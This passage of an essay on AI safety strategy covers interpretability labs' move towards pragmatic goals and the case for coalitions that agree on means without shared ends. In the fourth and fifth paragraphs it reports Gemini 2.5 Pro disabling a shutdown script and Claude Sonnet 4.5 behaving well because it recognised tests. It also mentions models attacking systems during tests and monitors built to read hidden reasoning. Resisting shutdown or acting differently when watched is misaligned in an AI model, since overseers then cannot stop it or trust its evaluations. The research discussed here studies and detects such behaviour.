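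Smith and colleagues cut back their work on sparse autoencoders. In September 2025, Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead, and in December his team explained what it would do instead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit that they had always hoped their work would make AGI safer but had mostly pursued a deep understanding of models in general. They had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and judged their progress by reconstruction error, without knowing how low the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible.

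This is a substitution error by the researchers' own account, though a fairly mild one. The team wanted understanding as a means to safety and used reconstruction error as a proxy for understanding, but for some months it lowered reconstruction error without checking whether this improved understanding or safety. The team also describes a bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. This supports Charbel-Raphaël's point about the attraction of the subject, and it comes from people who had reason to defend their work.

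The team now begins with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help when AGI arrives, and then chooses a proxy task on today's models. For example, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden goal and another group tries to discover it. A proxy task is good if success would make the team believe it had come closer to the North Star. The team still welcomes projects driven by curiosity, but it tries to see within about two weeks whether a direction is working. It recommends extending a project that has found no good proxy task only once before ending it.

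Another rule is to try the simplest method first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its mathematics problems took priority. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so an elaborate study of its internals was unnecessary.

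Simple methods such as behavioural tests sometimes fail. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misalignment rate of 0% because the model recognised the tests and behaved well. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic found a pattern in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself could have caused some of the bad behaviour, but Nanda and colleagues consider this unlikely. They also note that sparse autoencoders, despite the effort spent on them, did no better here than the simpler technique.

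A task used as a proxy for a goal can fail like any other proxy. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now", which would pass a benchmark but miss real deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that they do not explain who should look, or when. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that researchers will pursue scores at the expense of understanding, because only projects that beat a simple competing method will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Both warnings are fair, but a bad task is easier to notice than a bad measure of reconstruction, because people can say what a lie detector is supposed to do.

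### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic kept the more ambitious aim for longer. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

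DeepMind's explanation is mainly about disappointing results, whereas Lindsey emphasises new demand. Because models now leave more of their reasoning unwritten, Anthropic needs monitors that read their internal activity as well as what they write. After models attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic also needed to find out what they had been "thinking", and the team worked on those investigations. One would hope that a research group would respond this way when the danger changes. The explanation would also be convenient for a group whose long-term plan had stalled, and both could be true.

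Anthropic had already used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One model describes the activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that researchers used the tool to trace the model's odd habit of answering in Russian to badly formatted training data. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool also found signs in more than 5% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those 10, the model had not mentioned this suspicion in its written output. The tool gave a rate of 4% even on ordinary conversations, so a result just above 5% means little by itself. But the rate changed as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic. The first model may still sometimes describe thoughts that were not there.

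### Research with uses nobody can foresee

Some people think both companies have given up too much. A commenter on DeepMind's post argues that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and that people who insist on one will avoid the research that leads to breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. He also accuses much of AI safety research of making its own substitution error by optimising for "a really persuasive memo to send to politicians", though he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than that.

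Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that undirected curiosity drove AI to its present dangerous state. Nanda and colleagues concede that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They claim that researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

The field's record so far cannot show whether curiosity-driven research is worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a practical project reliably produces one unit of benefit, while a curiosity-driven project has a 1 in 200 chance of producing 300. The curiosity-driven project is the better bet because it produces 1.5 units on average, but 20 such projects would all fail 90% of the time. Abandoning basic research after those 20 failures would therefore be a mistake. However, someone who continued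 because the work was beautiful would look the same as someone who had calculated its expected benefit.

The ambitious aim may be recovering. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had misread the early evidence. They thought networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron and must be untangled before they can be studied. From preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports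 that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman took a particular interest in this work.

Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. testingthewaters admires the work but judges it against the purpose Elhage and colleagues stated in 2021, which included explaining what models do in unexpected situations and anticipating problems. Knowing what nearly every neuron does falls some way short of that purpose, for the same reason that an inspector could not tell from a list of features whether a model was safe.

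Patient researchers and researchers who have lost sight of the goal may both go years without a useful result, but they can be told apart by how they treat their evidence. Patient researchers compare their method with the simplest alternative, publish the comparison even when their method loses, and move people to other work if it keeps losing. DeepMind's team did all of this, which is why its mistake lasted months instead of a decade. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging the field by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability research. That is a sensible standard for mature methods but too strict for young ones, which could instead be judged by the predictions researchers make with them. If Cammarata is right, researchers should be able to study a model's neurons, name a failure that no behavioural test has found,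 and then produce it. If several years pass without such a prediction and the field is still reporting the share of neurons it can explain, that percentage will have become an end in itself, as reconstruction error did.

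## Reasons to pursue means without agreeing on ends

People disagree about the purpose of AI safety research and may never agree, which makes it harder to judge the field by its purpose. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) opens with a remark by John Stuart Mill about a similar difficulty. Mill thought happiness "much too complex and indefinite an end" to pursue except through secondary ends, and noticed that people with different ultimate ends often agree on the secondary ones. If he was right, it may be sensible to work on a means while saying little about the end.

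### Agreement without a shared theory

Sunstein argues that a legal system can make decisions even when people disagree about basic values, because they can reach incompletely theorized agreements. They agree on a result and a modest reason for it without trying to agree on fundamental principles. For example, the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, and they had no evidence about which detailed differences in sentences would deter people. So they based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

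Agreements like this let busy people decide quickly and live together afterwards. They also make defeat easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". But Sunstein warns that agreement does not make a rule good. Past sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, which the Commission would then have copied.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They want people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with people who worry about much more powerful AI. Both groups might support restrictions on AI tools that manipulate citizens, one because it dislikes surveillance and the other because it fears that a future government could lock in its values forever. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They think AI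 meets both conditions, but acknowledge that others may disagree on both.

Their historical evidence is suggestive. In 2003, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology reduced the field to a caricature. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, agreed on concrete policies and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But they also framed the public debate around ethical goals, so they did not entirely set ends aside.

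Stix and Maas acknowledge that adopting one policy quickly may cut short a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer another. They also acknowledge that a badly drafted agreement may use a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and hides the disagreement.

Sunstein's own example of a law that protects endangered species shows a further limit of the argument. Some supporters feel an obligation to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope that obscure species will yield medicines. Each has an end and can say how the law serves it. The argument therefore applies to a coalition whose members have different reasons for supporting a measure, but not to one whose members support it only because everyone else does.

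### What AI governance experts favour

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* tried to find out which means specialists wanted. In October and November 2022, the think tank wrote to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. It received 107 replies (47%). The survey asked how people would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. A comparable goal in global health would be a cheaper malaria vaccine.

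The survey also asked each person for a theory of victory, so it could have shown whether people with different endgames favour the same means. But when MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced the survey, they did not say which goals the respondents favoured or how far they disagreed. They put a summary in an online folder, which people at first had to ask to see, and set rules for sharing its contents. In a comment on the Rethink Priorities announcement, one of the organisers also wrote that the survey came before ChatGPT and might now seem to have odd omissions.

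Other surveys have found wide agreement on means. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies might adopt. On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed, according to GovAI's *New Survey*. The most disputed practice was avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which 16.2% opposed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts were divided about the danger, but only 17% thought safety work slowed progress and wasted time.

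*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is the closest match to Sunstein's idea, because its 76 experts came from fields as different as nuclear weapons, democracy and discrimination. Of the 27 measures they considered, three had more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk: sharing reports of safety incidents and security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release.

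These results show that people with different worries can support the same measures. They are weaker evidence that the measures work, since experts can share a mistake about a proxy. Respondents can also agree with 50 practices in a questionnaire without giving anything up. Disagreements are easier to see when a survey asks about priorities. *Survey of AI safety* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. But those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. People who share an end can therefore disagree about means because they expect AGI at different times.

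### Keeping options open

Some aims help in many of those futures, as Delaney and colleagues found with better cybersecurity at AI developers. However, a measure that helps everyone a little may be worth less than one that helps some people and harms others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four groups each have a different end. One measure raises the chance of achieving each end by 0.5 percentage points. Another raises the chance of one end by 6 points and lowers the others by 1 point each, for a higher average gain of (6 − 3) ÷ 4 = 0.75 points. One could still prefer the first measure, because it is doubtful that a gain for one group's end makes up for losses to the others.

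Option value is a separate benefit. It is what people gain by being able to choose after they have learned more:

option value = average result if people learn before choosing − best average result if they choose now

Suppose alignment is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and a government must either allow cautious development or impose a long halt. The table gives invented chances of a good outcome.

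| | Cautious development | Long halt |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 70% |
| Average | 65% | 75% |

A government that has to choose now should choose the halt, which gives 75%. If it can first find out which case it faces, it will allow development in the easy case and halt in the hard one, which gives an average of (90% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 80%. Being able to wait and choose therefore adds 5 percentage points, so a measure that keeps both choices available is worthwhile if it lowers the average by less than that. Waiting adds only 2 points if there is a 40% chance that the government will find out in time, and nothing if officials would impose the halt whatever they learned.

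People who say they are keeping options open should be able to say what they expect to learn, roughly when, and who would act differently as a result. Delaney and colleagues list relevant uncertainties, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between countries. If the date by which people expected an answer passes, and they keep waiting without a new reason to expect one, they have begun to treat keeping options open as a substitute for choosing rather than a way to choose better.

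Most measures also close some options. For instance, a large new data centre may let researchers test safety methods on stronger models, but it also makes a halt more expensive. We can't tell whether such a measure is flexible without comparing the options it opens with the ones it closes.

### Waystations

In the third essay of his series on how to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith discusses "waystations", milestones that fall short of the final goal but can be the main goals of current planning. His examples include a global pause, AI that does alignment research, a safety-minded international coalition, and much better ways of forecasting risk. He argues that a civilisation can cope with advanced AI if it can make progress on safety, judge how much danger it is in, and hold back when necessary. A good waystation improves at least one of these abilities or provides better researchers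 to work on them.

People sometimes defend intermediate aims by arguing that the final goal is too uncertain to plan for. Carlsmith's claim is narrower. He doesn't know how hard the technical problem will be, but he names two results he wants. Both avoid losing control of AI, but the better one also gets the main benefits of superintelligence, while the other gives up some of them. He doesn't try to plan beyond that to a good future in general.

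Planners can sometimes justify an intermediate aim without knowing the final goal. A hiker who does not know where the road is can sensibly climb a ridge to see further, but she would not have that reason to walk to a lake. Similarly, planners who know very little about the final goal can defend aims that improve people's knowledge or judgement. It is much harder to defend an aim such as a particular distribution of computing power in this way, because whether it helps depends on what people want to do next.

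Carlsmith adds a condition that excludes many weak plans. Whoever reaches a waystation "still needs to plot an overall path", and a good plan makes it clear why the rest of that path becomes much easier from there. He describes the strategy of MIRI's leaders as pausing, then enhancing human intelligence, perhaps by copying human brains onto computers, so that more capable people could solve alignment. This may not work, but it makes the purpose of the pause clear.

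AI that does alignment research is a harder case. According to *Survey of AI safety*, some people at the 2026 summit regarded it as a viable strategy, while others questioned whether it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Its supporters could answer by showing that such an AI would speed up safety research more than everything else. Without such evidence, they have only described a stage that AI development may reach anyway.

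Calling a goal a waystation is no longer a good defence of it if people reach it and nobody can say what has become easier. This may be hard to notice in a coalition because, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay observed, one strategy may treat as an endgame what another treats as an intermediate stage. If a pause were achieved, for example, some supporters would think their work was finished, while others would think it could now begin.

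### Whose end gets named

A coalition that tried to settle such differences in advance might never form. The 2026 survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment", and respondents differed even about this outcome, which everyone at the summit would seem to want to avoid. One did not count a future without today's humans as disempowerment, provided that considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another thought that ceding control would probably end badly whatever alignment methods people used. Both could support the same audit law now, even though they probably couldn't agree on a description of success.

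Choosing an official end also gives power to whoever chooses it. One commenter on Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* noted that a few thinkers regard AI as humanity's "mind children" and would accept human extinction as a kind of victory. He ruled this out because it contradicts shared human values. Most people would agree with him, but somebody would have to decide which values count as shared in less extreme cases. The survey ran into this problem when it reported a strong preference for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic replied that the organisers had invited like-minded people and promoted essays in favour of that priority. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk. An organiser answered that the attendees' votes had decided which essays got the most attention, and that many attendees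 had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

These are good reasons for a coalition not to adopt a single official end, but not for its members to conceal their own. Sunstein's advice to avoid grand theories is mainly for judges, who were not elected to remake society. He sees no such taboo in democratic politics, where movements for women's rights and the environment openly argued from large principles. Members of an AI coalition can likewise publish their different ends and still campaign together.

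Leaving ends unstated does not prevent one group from imposing its vision either. If a measure creates a powerful institution without a stated purpose, the people who run the institution will choose one. The argument for leaving ends unstated therefore works best for measures that are modest and easy to reverse. It fails when the measure itself determines which end is achieved, because members who want a different end then risk losing it if they don't ask what the measure is for.

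### A coalition that divides over when to stop

We can extend Sunstein's example of species protection to show what happens after people agree on a means. In an imaginary legislature of 100 members, 30 support a law to protect a rare frog because they hope the frog will yield a medicine, 25 because they want to keep its wetland stable, and 20 because they think people have a duty to the frog itself. The other 25 oppose the law because it stops a road. Each supporter will vote to keep the law only as long as it serves their own end.

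| What happens | Votes for the law | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament considers the law | 75 | 25 |
| Chemists learn to make the medicine without the frog | 45 | 55 |
| A commoner frog takes over its role in the wetland | 20 | 80 |

After the chemists' discovery, the members who wanted medicine may accuse the others of keeping a rule for its own sake, and the others may accuse them of betraying the cause. Both accusations would be false, since everyone is still pursuing the end they started with. They had agreed on the law without discussing what would make it unnecessary.

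Supporters of a halt on AI training could divide in the same way. Some might want time to solve alignment, some might want to protect jobs, and others might want to prevent a dictatorship. If researchers found a reliable method of alignment, the first group might want to lift the halt at once, but the second would have no reason to. The third might fear that perfectly obedient AI would make a dictatorship easier to establish.

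Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, writes that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. This helps them adopt a measure, but it helps less with deciding when to lift it, because that depends on what the measure was for. Stix and Maas foresaw that such an agreement might suddenly break down over a question nobody had considered.

The members could still agree on a procedure. If repealing the frog law took 60 votes, the law would survive the chemists' discovery but not the arrival of the more common frog. If the law lapsed unless a majority renewed it, it would end at the first renewal vote after the discovery. A high bar for repeal protects the law from members who change their minds for bad reasons, as binding rules are meant to, but it also keeps the law in place when most members no longer need it. The procedure affects who wins,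 so supporters will probably agree on one more easily before they know which of their ends will be met first.
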